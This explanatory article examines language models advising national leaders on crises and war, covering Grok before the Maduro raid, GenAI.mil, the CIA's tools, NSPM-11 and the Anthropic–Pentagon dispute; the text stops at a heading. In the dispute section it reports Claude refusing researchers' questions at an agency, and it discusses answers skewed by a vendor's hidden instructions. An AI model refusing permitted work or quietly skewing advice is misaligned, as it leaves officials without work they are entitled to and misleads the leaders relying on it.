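# AI advisers in heads of government's crisis and war decisions

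## How a war decision reaches a leader, and what an AI adviser is

Presidents and prime ministers rely on advice when they decide whether their countries threaten force, use it or stop using it. For most of history that advice came from people, but since 2023 some of it has come from language models. These are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer a written or spoken request with new text. An AI adviser is a language model whose output informs a leader's decision, whether the leader or a staff member types the question. Euronews' *Did Trump order Maduro's kidnapping based on Grok's advice?* (2026) relays a TIME magazine report that President Donald Trump asked Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, how Venezuelans would react if US forces captured Nicolás Maduro. Știrile ProTV's *Dezvăluire Time* puts the session about a month before the raid of 3 January 2026 that captured him.

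The leader decides whether to fight at all and when to stop. Military staffs make most of the decisions about which targets to strike on the battlefield.

### From warning to public explanation

A crisis decision has seven steps: warning, assessment, question, options, discussion, choice and public explanation. Leaders skip some steps and return to others. Who carries out each step depends on the constitution. In a presidential system, such as the American one, a single elected person has the power to order the use of force, while in a cabinet system, such as the British one, a prime minister governs with ministers who answer to parliament.

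A warning is a sign that something has changed, such as satellite photographs of a launch site, an intercepted order or a call from an allied government. In both the United States and Britain, it usually comes from an intelligence agency, the armed forces or an embassy. It means little until it has been assessed, which involves working out what explains it and how sure anyone can be. The American agencies do this under the Director of National Intelligence, and the National Intelligence Council combines their views. Treverton (2026), in *How the National Security Council typically functions*, recalls that the National Intelligence Council, which he chaired under Barack Obama, sent a steady stream of assessments to the officials preparing decisions. In Britain, the heads of the agencies and senior officials from the main departments meet as the Joint Intelligence Committee and agree on a single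 text for ministers.

An intelligence assessment is not supposed to recommend a policy. That limit matters when people later argue about whether the analysis or the decision was at fault. O'Neill (2026), in *Iran, Trump, and the Misapplied Label of Intelligence Failure*, argues that in the war with Iran, which began with the American and Israeli attack of 28 February 2026, the failure lay in the president's decision-making, not the agencies' analysis. But officials can also shift the line between assessment and policy. In March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, declined to tell senators whether her agency had estimated if and when Iran would threaten the US mainland. She said the intelligence community was not responsible for deciding what counts as an imminent threat. Treverton found this answer odd because the hearing was about the community's own threat assessment.

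Someone then has to turn the assessment into a question that a leader can decide. The same photographs could lead to a meeting about how to destroy the missiles or one about whether the country can live with them. In Washington, the national security adviser does this job. The Trump administration's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), a presidential memorandum, lets council members propose agenda items and has the adviser decide which to include. In London, the prime minister sets the agenda, with support from the cabinet secretary and a national security adviser.

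Under the memorandum, committees of assistant secretaries draft the options, a Deputies Committee of second-ranking officials makes sure the analysis is ready for a decision, and a Principals Committee of cabinet-rank officials develops recommendations for the president. The council's staff must set out the risks and costs of every option, report disagreements accurately, and add options of its own where the departments have offered too few. The result is an option paper, which sets out the courses of action from which the leader chooses. Treverton says that administrations see the council as an honest broker, one that makes sure the leader hears every serious view fairly stated, especially when the State and Defense Departments disagree. In Britain, the departments write the papers and a secretariat in the Cabinet Office assembles them. The Chief of the Defence Staff presents the military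 options, and the Attorney General advises whether they are lawful.

Practice can look very different. According to The Irish Times' *US attack on Iran shows Donald Trump’s preference for instinct over strategy* (2026), Trump wants the National Security Council to carry out his decisions rather than generate options, and he cut its staff by at least two-thirds. Ynetnews' *How Trump’s gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown*, relaying a CNN investigation, puts the cut at more than half, from about 200 people. Marco Rubio is both secretary of state and national security adviser, so the broker between the departments also runs one of them. CNN reported that the White House kept military planners out of the pre-war discussions, then suddenly needed them to move forces to the region. Two former officials saw speed as an advantage of a small council. The White House rejects the criticism.

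Discussion brings in the principals, the ministers and chiefs who advise the leader in person. Under the formal American rule, the Principals Committee has a consensus only if every voting member present backs the same option or formally abstains. Otherwise the matter goes to the council that the president chairs. Before the attack on Iran the group was small. The Irish Times lists Rubio, Vice President JD Vance, the CIA director John Ratcliffe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Dan Caine, and Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East. Cancryn (2026), in *Vance, Rubio and others in Trump’s inner circle preached caution on Iran*, reports that Vance at first argued against the war and that Caine laid out what could go wrong. Once the aides thought war was inevitable, they resisted little, and Vance began urging a fast, decisive attack. A British prime minister holds the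 same discussion with colleagues who have their own standing in the party and who must defend the outcome in public or resign, as Robin Cook did over Iraq in 2003.

In the United States, the president alone makes the decision to use force. Only Congress can declare war, but it last did so in 1942, and presidents have since acted on looser authorisations or on none. A British prime minister can also legally order the use of force without parliament's consent, but cannot sustain it for long without the cabinet's support. Some cabinet systems restrict the leader more. Israel's basic law requires a decision by the government or a ministerial committee before the state starts a war, and German law requires the Bundestag's consent before armed forces go into action abroad.

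Then the government has to explain its decision, from the White House podium or in the House of Commons, where members can question the prime minister on the spot. The explanation ought to match the reasons for the choice. In March 2026 the Irish Times counted several explanations from the Trump administration in three days for its attack on Iran. Rubio said Israel was going to act anyway, so the United States had to strike before Iran hit back at American bases. Trump said he thought Iran was going to attack first, and that he might have forced Israel's hand. His press secretary said he had "a good feeling" Iran would soon strike. Outsiders cannot tell which of these reasons came before the order.

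### What a language model does with a request

Developers train a language model to predict the next word from the words before it, as *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024) explains. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text until the answer is complete. Developers also train the model on examples and ratings of good answers, so that the likely continuation of a question is a useful reply. Newer models write out long intermediate reasoning before they reply, and many can search the web along the way, but they still generate text one token at a time. Nothing in this process checks whether a sentence is true. A model can therefore produce invented content that reads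 as fluently as the rest of its answer, and the 2024 paper warns that in an armed conflict even a tool that only summarises could do catastrophic damage if its inventions informed senior decisions.

The model continues a text that is longer than what the user typed. The text begins with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the vendor or the operator that the user usually does not see. These instructions can set the tone, rule out subjects, or describe whom the model is working for. Earlier turns of the conversation often follow, and then the prompt, meaning the user's question and any attached documents.

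Software may also add documents by retrieval, picking them from a library before the model answers. In a common method, the software splits the library into short passages and turns each one into a list of numbers that roughly captures its subject. It does the same with the question, then gives the model the handful of passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Crises need this step because the model's training ended before events such as last night's missile test. If the software passes on ten passages and ranks the crucial cable eleventh, the cable has no effect on the answer, and a reader can't tell from the answer that it exists.

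All of this has to fit into the context window, the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. Some commercial models now accept about a million tokens, or several long books. A government's files on a hostile state are far longer, so a person or program has to cut or summarise them first.

A model may give two different answers to the same question, mainly because the software usually draws each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, instead of taking the most probable one. For example, a model completing "If we blockade the port, they will probably..." might give "negotiate" a probability of 50 per cent, "wait" 30 and "retaliate" 20 (these numbers are made up). About one answer in five would then start from retaliation. Because the model continues from the words already chosen, the rest of that answer would also be about retaliation, including what form it would take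 and what forces the leader should move to meet it.

Operators can narrow the spread with a setting called temperature, T, which raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, the three figures become 65.8, 23.7 and 10.5 per cent, and close to zero the answer nearly always starts with "negotiate". Lowering the temperature makes the answers more consistent but no more likely to be right.

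Much of the variation in real use has more ordinary causes. Two officials may believe they asked the same question when the model received different text. One of them may have used a different system prompt, continued an old conversation, or asked an hour later, when retrieval found a new report. Vendors also update models without changing the name. A leader who reads one answer has seen only one of the possible answers, and cannot tell how much they vary without asking again.

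### Analyst's tool, drafter, direct voice

A model can enter the seven steps at several places, and the place largely settles who is in a position to catch its mistakes.

An analyst can use a language model as a tool during warning and assessment. By 2024, according to *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications*, thousands of analysts across the eighteen US intelligence agencies used the CIA's Osiris to get annotated summaries of public material and answers to their queries. The analyst writes the prompt, can open the sources, and rewrites the result before a superior reads it. What reaches the president is an agency's judgement in the agency's own words, and the president may not know that a model contributed to it.

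An AI drafter works closer to the leader, writing or condensing what the leader will read, such as the summary of a long assessment, an option paper or a speech. The draft can go out under an official's name with the model's selection and order of points almost unchanged. An official who approves a twelve-page draft an hour before a meeting will look for errors in it, but will find it much harder to notice an option it left out.

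A leader may also consult the model directly, alongside human advisers. The leader chooses the words, probably has a preferred answer in mind, and need not tell anyone what the model wrote. The memorandum of January 2025 gives the Principals Committee a notetaker and lets a voting member who disputes the minutes challenge them within three business days, but it makes no similar provision for a president who consults a chatbot alone.

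It is less clear how a group would treat such a voice if everyone could hear it. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) led technology and regional experts through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan, with a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain their likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know more about the system and the reasons for its recommendations, and to weigh its proposals against those of the human specialists present. It became "just another voice in the process". This is mildly reassuring, though the experts had no real assistant to consult, no country was at risk, and technology experts are unusually likely to ask how a machine works.

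The same chatbot can also fill more than one of these roles in a single decision. For example, a staff member might paste a chatbot's paragraph into an option paper. If the leader is unsure about the paper and asks the same chatbot the same question, they may mistake its agreement for an independent second opinion.

### Why advice counts for more in a crisis

A ministry that gets bad advice on milk prices can usually correct the mistake next season. In a crisis, leaders may have only hours or days to decide, and no time to commission another study. A model that answers in seconds seems useful then, but the discussions that Chivvis and Kavanagh report partly suggested that it could also slow decisions, because officials have to spend scarce time interpreting and authenticating its output.

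Secrecy keeps out people who might spot an error. Under the American memorandum, it is one of the reasons the national security adviser may limit attendance. John F. Kennedy kept his discussions secret during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but as Treverton points out, every part of the National Security Council had someone present and Kennedy sought outside expertise on the Soviet Union. A public chatbot is poorly suited to secret discussions because it answers from public information unless someone gives it classified material, which may itself be a breach. Small groups also raise the stakes, since one extra voice among five advisers is a large share of the discussion.

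There are also few precedents to learn from, because nuclear-armed states have come close to war with each other only a handful of times. A model's training text may include thousands of books and articles about the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but they all describe a single case.

A leader who attacks never sees what waiting would have brought. Rehearsal does not fully make up for this. The US military had practised for years for an Iranian closure of the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes, yet the administration still underestimated Tehran's willingness to close it, according to an account relayed by Ynetnews. Unlike a chess program, which gets a result from every game, an adviser on a war gets only one result, often late, and people go on disputing what it proved.

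Advice from an AI follows the same path as any other advice. People and software select the evidence, someone words the question, the model produces an answer, and the leader and then the leader's colleagues interpret it. Finally, the government tells the public why it acted and may cite the model's answer as one of the reasons.

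## What governments and leaders have used, 2023 to 2026

There is plenty of evidence that government staffs use language models, but hardly any that a leader has used one to decide on war. Pentagon officials say on the record that 1.7 million of the department's people have used its AI platform. The nearest case of a head of government using a model while weighing an attack is Trump's session with Grok before the Venezuela raid. *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026) bases its account of the session on an unnamed official who was present. Two House Democrats have asked the White House to preserve the chats, according to *Did Trump Ask AI for Advice on Maduro?* (Tech Times UK, 2026).

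### Leaders and ministers

The clearest admission by a serving leader came from Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson, who told the newspaper Dagens Industri in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, for a second opinion. He said he asked them what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. After critics objected, his spokesman said he did not give the chatbots security-sensitive information. Kristersson could still have asked about sanctions or a troop deployment without including such information, and nobody outside his office knows whether he did.

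The magazine New Scientist reported in March 2025 that it had used freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. Kyle had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "antimatter" and "digital inclusion" meant. None of these questions concerned a decision on war. The release shows that a minister's chats can count as official information, but the same law exempts national security material, so a similar request about a crisis would probably fail.

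Other leaders have used AI partly for show. In March 2023 Romania's prime minister, Nicolae Ciucă, introduced "Ion", a system meant to inform his government of what citizens were saying online, and called it his honorary adviser. Two months later Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, read parliament a speech and then told members that ChatGPT had written part of it.

In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a national AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella a minister responsible for public procurement, a role far removed from decisions about war. The Emirati federal cabinet also deals largely with domestic administration, and no public evidence shows that its AI system has advised on the use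 of force.

### The Pentagon's platform

The largest documented use is at the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a website where service members, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial language models, starting with Google's Gemini. Executive Gov reports that the department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026, both cleared for sensitive but unclassified material.

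James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, says that roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began, before GenAI.mil launched. The department claimed a million unique users two months after the launch, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, and 1.7 million by the start of July, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*. In the platform's ninth month, the figure was still 1.7 million, out of about three million personnel. Mazol gave the same figure in September and put the number of near-daily users at about half a million, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*.

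These counts aren't fully consistent. That same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher number from another senior official. The number of people who have ever used a website can't be smaller than the number who used it in one week, so at least one of the figures is out of date or counts something other than people, though the order of magnitude seems right.

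User counts are weak evidence of influence on decisions. Early users praised GenAI.mil for writing memos, making slides and drafting award nominations, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, while some officials worried about invented content and leaks. Christina Dance, an adviser at the software company Workday, credits the platform's success to its focus on paperwork and says the department has kept autonomous AI out of operational decisions. But some of that paperwork goes to lawmakers, who oversee wars. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials using the platform for reports to them. The department also lists planning and policy among the uses of its version of ChatGPT, and option papers begin in planning and policy offices.

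Classification is the main barrier to this kind of use in crisis decisions. Staff may not paste a secret cable into an unclassified chatbot, so for now they can't lawfully use the platform to summarise most of the intelligence behind an option paper. Mazol says that the department will put the most advanced models on its secret and top secret networks as well. Some classified systems outside GenAI.mil already have them. Once the models are on the networks where officials write option papers, they will be able to condense a sensitive assessment for a principal in a few seconds.

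In October 2025 Major General William Taylor, who commanded the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters that he was using ChatGPT to try to improve his decisions as a commander. He was talking about leading his own force, which is very different from deciding whether to start a war.

### Intelligence agencies and diplomats

In 2024 CIA analysts had a search and summary tool. In January 2025 The New York Times reported that the agency had gone further and built a chatbot that lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The chatbot is meant to help predict how the real leaders would behave. Trump reportedly wanted something very similar from Grok about the Venezuelan public, but at the CIA a trained analyst reads the answer first.

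In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had produced its first intelligence report without human involvement. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that he expects "AI co-workers" in all of the CIA's analytic platforms within two years. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* says they would draft assessments, check findings and spot trends, while people kept the important decisions. Ellis also said the agency had tested 300 AI projects over the previous year. Neither article identifies the report's subject or readers, so it may have been a trivial test.

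Ratcliffe, the CIA director and one of the few advisers in the room before the attack on Iran, favours adopting AI quickly. *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agency can't wait for a risk-free approach because there isn't one. *AI and expertise*, by an analyst writing under the pen name William Martin, describes intelligence as leaders delegating their senses and sense-making to a service. A service that gives part of this work to a model is delegating it a second time.

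Nothing on the public record shows a language model drafting the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary that the agencies prepare for the president each day, or choosing its contents. But analysts who contribute to the brief work for agencies that use these tools, so a model has probably been used on some of the material behind it. The risk of error is real at lower levels. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how a false report about a Chinese ship set off military planning during the Iran war.

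The State Department has had an internal chatbot, StateChat, since 2024, and diplomats use it to draft, translate and summarise unclassified text. There is no comparable public record of a tool or user count for National Security Council staff.

### The June 2026 memorandum

Joe Biden set the first detailed American rules for this kind of use in National Security Memorandum 25, in October 2024. The framework published with it included two prohibitions that bear directly on advice to a president. It barred agencies from using AI to remove a human from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. It also barred them from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless they clearly warned readers of this.

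On 5 June 2026 Trump replaced the memorandum and its guidance with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). Under the new memorandum, agencies must give national security staff the most advanced models "without delay" and close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to these staff. It also requires a training curriculum and new methods for testing AI systems. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for respecting the law and civil liberties.

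Neither of the two earlier prohibitions appears in the public text. The memorandum called for a classified annex and a new governance policy within 90 days, and either may include them. If neither does, an agency could now send up a report like the one Ellis described without telling its readers that no person wrote it. The memorandum also has no rule on how officials should present a model's output to the president, or on what the president may ask a chatbot himself.

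The administration justifies the change on grounds of speed. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House called Biden's memorandum outdated and said it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new text only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

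One clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, degrade or materially change an AI system their people depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This is sensible for an AI adviser, because an official who asks the same question in March and in June should know whether the model has changed. But the clause covers systems that agencies have adopted for their missions, so it probably wouldn't cover a public chatbot on a leader's phone.

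### Anthropic, the Pentagon and who may refuse

That clause resulted from a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first to put frontier models on classified US networks. According to Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, agencies reportedly used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. During contract talks, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic says it asked for two exceptions: fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, the day before the attack on Iran, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

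The military seems to have used Claude in both of the year's operations. Dnes.bg's *След тайна среща с Мъск* relays a Wall Street Journal report that US forces used it in the raid that captured Maduro, though its exact role is unclear. Truthout's *Trump Used Grok to Help Talk Him Into Illegal Invasion of Venezuela* describes the role as help with planning. For Iran, CNBC reported that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations even after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). None of these reports describes Claude as involved in the decision to attack. Planning can still influence that decision, since a president is more likely to order a raid that looks quick and easy in the plan.

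Federal courts have split over the two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a judge in California blocked one as "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). She left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists the evidence that persuaded the majority: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had claimed that a potential military operation would breach its terms of use. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain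 Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes. The court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider.

Anthropic says it never tried to stop officials from asking Claude whether to go to war. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, describes wider restrictions, and said in November that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Even under the terms he describes, a president could have gotten Claude's advice on an ultimatum. But the dispute reduced the choice of models. Michael says the Pentagon no longer uses Claude for "war activities", so staff have one fewer model for checking another's answers.

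The Pentagon reasonably worries about refusals in the middle of an operation. For a leader deciding whether to begin one, though, an answer skewed by a vendor's hidden instructions is more dangerous than a refusal, because the leader would notice a refusal and look elsewhere but would have no reason to do so after a skewed answer.

### Other governments

Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was using AI by 2024, according to Semafor. Much less is documented about most other countries than about the United States, and the evidence comes mainly from research papers and press investigations.

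Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had published a paper on ChatBIT, a military question-answering model they built on Meta's freely available Llama. The paper shows that they built a prototype, but not that any headquarters uses it. There is no public evidence that China's leaders have used a language model in their deliberations.

In March 2025 The Guardian and the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was training a language model on intercepted Arabic conversations so that analysts could ask it about people the unit monitors. Most of the sources were unnamed. Such a tool could influence assessments that reach the Israeli cabinet, but the articles did not report that it had.

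South Korea's best-documented step came in February 2025, when its defence and foreign ministries blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on work computers because of concerns about data security. Ministries usually block only tools their staff might use, so the ban may be a sign of everyday chatbot use, but it doesn't show what officials ask chatbots.

### How strong the evidence is

The table sorts the main cases by type of evidence. An official announcement is good evidence that a tool exists, but a department that wants its staff to adopt the tool has an interest in reporting high usage.

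| Evidence | User and date | Use | Known link to a leader's decision on force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by the user | Ulf Kristersson, Sweden, 2025 | Second opinions from ChatGPT and Le Chat | None |
| Confirmed by the user | Mette Frederiksen, Denmark, 2023 | Part of a speech | None |
| Confirmed by the user | US Defense Department, from December 2025 (Harper) | GenAI.mil, mostly for office work | None |
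| Confirmed by the user | CIA, April 2026 (Semafor) | A report without human involvement | Readers unknown |
| Announced by the government | United Arab Emirates, from January 2026 | AI system as advisory cabinet member | None |
| Shown by documents | Peter Kyle, Britain, 2025 | Policy questions, podcasts, definitions | None |
| Shown by documents | Chinese military researchers, 2024 | Prototype question-answering model | None |
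| Reported, mainly from unnamed sources | Donald Trump, December 2025 (Cortellessa) | Questions to Grok about Venezuela | Came before the raid; influence unproven |
| Reported, mainly from unnamed sources | US military, Venezuela and Iran, 2026 (Dnes.bg, Freedom Bunker) | Claude in support of operations | Supported the operations; no known part in the decisions |
| Reported, mainly from unnamed sources | Israel's Unit 8200, 2025 | Model trained on intercepted conversations | None |

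The lack of confirmed cases in the last column is only weak evidence that leaders don't consult chatbots about war. The public knows about Kristersson's habit because he mentioned it in an interview, and about Kyle's because a journalist requested the records. A president who consults a chatbot about a war has little reason to say so, and American law generally keeps presidential records closed to public requests until five years after the president leaves office.

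## Where an AI adviser fits in a leader's advisory system

How leaders organise their advisers largely determines how many people can dispute an AI adviser's answer before the leader acts on it. In a 1974 study of six presidents, from Franklin Roosevelt to Richard Nixon, Richard Tanner Johnson found three basic approaches, which are summarised in Kirkus Reviews' *MANAGING THE WHITE HOUSE*. In a formalistic system, such as Dwight Eisenhower's, information and decisions move through a hierarchy, and the president discusses briefs that others have prepared. Roosevelt used a competitive system, giving subordinates overlapping jobs in the hope that their clashes would produce good policy. John F. Kennedy used a collegial system, working through problems with his advisers as a team.

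Under Eisenhower's method, an AI-drafted paragraph would pass through several offices before the president read it. Each office could correct it, but might also assume that an earlier one already had. Under Roosevelt's, rival officials would bring competing AI-assisted cases, and he would have to judge between them himself. An article in *Channels* (Fall 2018) calls this burden the fatal flaw of the competitive method, because few presidents have the time or temperament for it. Kennedy's advisers could have challenged the AI's answer on the spot, if they were willing to. According to Dickinson and Yuen's *Decisionmaking in the White House* (2013), most presidents since Johnson wrote have used some version of the formalistic approach.

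Johnson thought that each type had strengths and weaknesses and that none was best. The political scientist Tyler Jost is less neutral in *Bureaucracies at War*, which compares the rules that govern how diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers inform a leader. In integrated institutions, these officials have access to the leader, share information and challenge one another. In siloed institutions, each department reports to the leader but has little contact with the others. In fragmented institutions, officials have little access to the leader.

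Pakistan's advisory system was siloed in the 1990s. A cabinet committee let diplomatic, defence and intelligence officials brief the prime minister, but little below that level made them share what they knew with each other. In 1999 Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif believed that an incursion into Indian-held Kashmir, at Kargil, would bring no strong diplomatic response, although Pakistan's diplomats knew it would. India moved towards an integrated system in the late 1990s, when it set up a National Security Council with coordinators and committees for sharing information. The Soviet system was closer to fragmented for much of Nikita Khrushchev's rule, because neither the foreign ministry nor the KGB had a seat on the main advisory bodies.

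In Jost's data, which cover 152 countries from 1946 to 2015, leaders with integrated institutions achieved their goals in international crises more often than other leaders. Mastro (2025), in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, thinks Jost's biggest contribution is the finding that institutional design predicts performance better than whether a country is a democracy. By Jost's count, states have fallen short of their goals in over half of the crises they started since the Second World War. Often somebody in the government already had the information leaders were missing. Before the United States escalated in Vietnam in 1965, for example, repeated war games had forecast that bombing would not make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South.

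Mastro objects that Jost treats the information inside bureaucracies as clearer than it is, and that leaders may bend even accurate intelligence to fit their beliefs. Leaders also choose how to organise their advisers, and one who shuts officials out may be someone who would have misjudged the crisis anyway. The benefit of integration could therefore be smaller than the raw comparison suggests, but the finding still gives some reason to worry about any AI adviser that lets a leader skip the argument between departments.

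A cabinet system such as Britain's has an additional check. A prime minister who relied on an AI adviser would have to persuade the ministers who must defend the decision, and they can ask officials in their own departments whether the AI's answer is right. This check works only if the ministers have something in writing to examine. Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence on Iraq's weapons found that officials had written good papers before the war, but that the cabinet did not discuss them and relied heavily on spoken briefings from three senior ministers.

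### In the departments

AI-assisted analysis gets the most checking when it starts in a department, where the analyst's supervisor and other agencies with their own sources can question it. This checking works better on some subjects than on others. The political scientist Robert Schub argues that departments usually know more about an adversary's military than about its politics, because analysts can often observe the number and location of its forces. If a model miscounts missile launchers, a colleague with satellite photographs can quickly correct it. If it predicts that a regime would collapse after a week of bombing, colleagues have no comparable evidence to refute it, and they may accept a well-written prediction because they have no better one.

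Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that an agency that builds its own AI system could gain power over the others, since the system is likely to reflect its developers' assumptions. The agencies with the most money will probably build the best systems, which in Washington favours the Defense Department. Diplomats who doubted an answer from the Pentagon's system might have no comparable tool to check it with.

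If nobody outside the department can contest the analysis, the leader no longer hears useful disagreements between agencies. When the State Department and the CIA read the same cable differently, for example, a president learns that the evidence is weak.

### In the staff's papers

The next place is the national security staff, which turns the departments' work into papers for the leader. In the United States, most of the staff are detailees, officials on loan from the agencies. The Middle East Institute describes them as among the government's most knowledgeable experts on their region or function. If a Treasury paper claims that sanctions will hold, a Treasury detailee can ring the person who wrote it and ask how sure they are.

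The head of the staff is supposed to be the honest broker, and Brent Scowcroft is the usual model. Before George H. W. Bush authorised force against Iraq, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the State Department and the Treasury reported to Scowcroft on the coalition, the sanctions and the oil market. According to Ynetnews, the historian John Gans told CNN that this process was the "gold standard", but that Bush stopped holding formal council meetings as the war went on.

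A language model could do some of a broker's work. If it had every department's paper, it could flag a view that was left out of the summary. But the broker also has to tell a cabinet secretary that a paper isn't ready, or tell the president that he has not heard the case against his favourite option, and these jobs depend more on the broker's standing than on reading the papers.

The most specific plan for using AI at this point comes from Benjamin Jensen and Jose Macias of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into the Next National Security Council*, addressed to the incoming Trump administration, they proposed archiving the council's decision memos and "summaries of conclusions", which record what its meetings decided, and tuning a language model on them. Staff would use the model alongside new intelligence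 estimates to summarise past debates, draft questions for the departments and help produce a list of options. Planners could also use AI to generate scenarios and test a strategy against them. On Ukraine, for instance, the new team could quickly review the Biden administration's fears of escalation and look for new options.

Jensen and Macias say that the model would not replace experts and that vendors could already build it. Both claims seem reasonable, but the two report no trial. Their hope for recommendations based on data instead of assumptions is too optimistic, because a summary of conclusions may leave out a rejected objection or the reason someone gave in. A model tuned on such papers would learn what past administrations wrote down, and staff would need to remember the rest. If they can't, the paper could omit an option that no one in the room knows about.

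### In the meeting

At the meeting itself, everyone present can hear the AI adviser and argue with it, but it is harder to say whether they would. The best evidence on which advisers influence decisions is about human advisers. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Role of Advisors* that leaders depend on advisers for information and analysis but also design the process to regulate their influence. The same four political scientists had earlier gathered the records of 2,685 meetings in which American presidents discussed foreign policy between 1947 and 1988. They estimated how hawkish, or ready to favour force, each of 1,134 participants was by comparing their backgrounds with those of officials who had answered surveys.

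In about one in three of their contributions to a sample of the meetings, presidents asked others for information, ideas or recommendations. The advice also affected decisions. When the researchers weighted each adviser by how much they spoke, the expected number of threats and other hostile decisions towards adversaries was more than three times as high with the most hawkish group of advisers as with the least hawkish. The president's own hawkishness had no consistent effect, but this result is weak because the data cover only eight presidents. Presidents also choose whom to invite, and the researchers could only partly correct for that by taking account of each meeting's agenda and comparing meetings under the same president.

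If an AI model counts as an adviser, its general leaning towards force or restraint matters more than any single answer. Unlike a hawkish official, who can miss a meeting or leave the government, a model with a consistent leaning could influence every meeting and the papers prepared for it.

FIU's *Advisory Influence in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2023), the abstract of a talk by Schub on research with co-authors, reports that hawks got their way more often because others deferred to them, as did advisers who put in more effort before the meeting. Experience and social connections gave no advantage. A language model has no war record to inspire deference, but it can produce twenty pages of preparation in a minute. If well-prepared advisers win because they know more, those pages will increase the model's influence only where they are right. If they win partly because colleagues take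 visible work as a sign of care, the pages will increase the model's influence even though nobody took that care.

The Taiwan blockade exercise that Chivvis and Kavanagh ran for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives a little direct evidence, though they don't report how many experts took part. They looked at AI's effect on speed, misperception, groupthink and the balance between agencies. The experts treated the imaginary assistant as one more voice, but one expert compared having an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that an assistant could help by attacking the preferred strategy, but that experts might hesitate to contradict a system with a reputation for knowing everything.

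In the scenario, China had AI too. At one point, a fake video showed Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. The organisers expected that it could create public pressure for a tougher American response even if officials doubted it. At another, intelligence indicated that China had taken humans out of part of its decision-making. The experts could no longer tell whether a Chinese move came from a person or a machine, which made China's intentions very hard to read. Chivvis and Kavanagh thought policymakers' training and earlier experience with AI might determine whether it helped or hurt, and they favoured agreed limits on its use that would include China.

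In a real cabinet, the influence of an AI model's answer would probably depend on who presented it. Advisers can readily question an answer that a junior analyst reads out, but if the president reads it out, they have to decide whether to contradict the president.

### On the leader's own device

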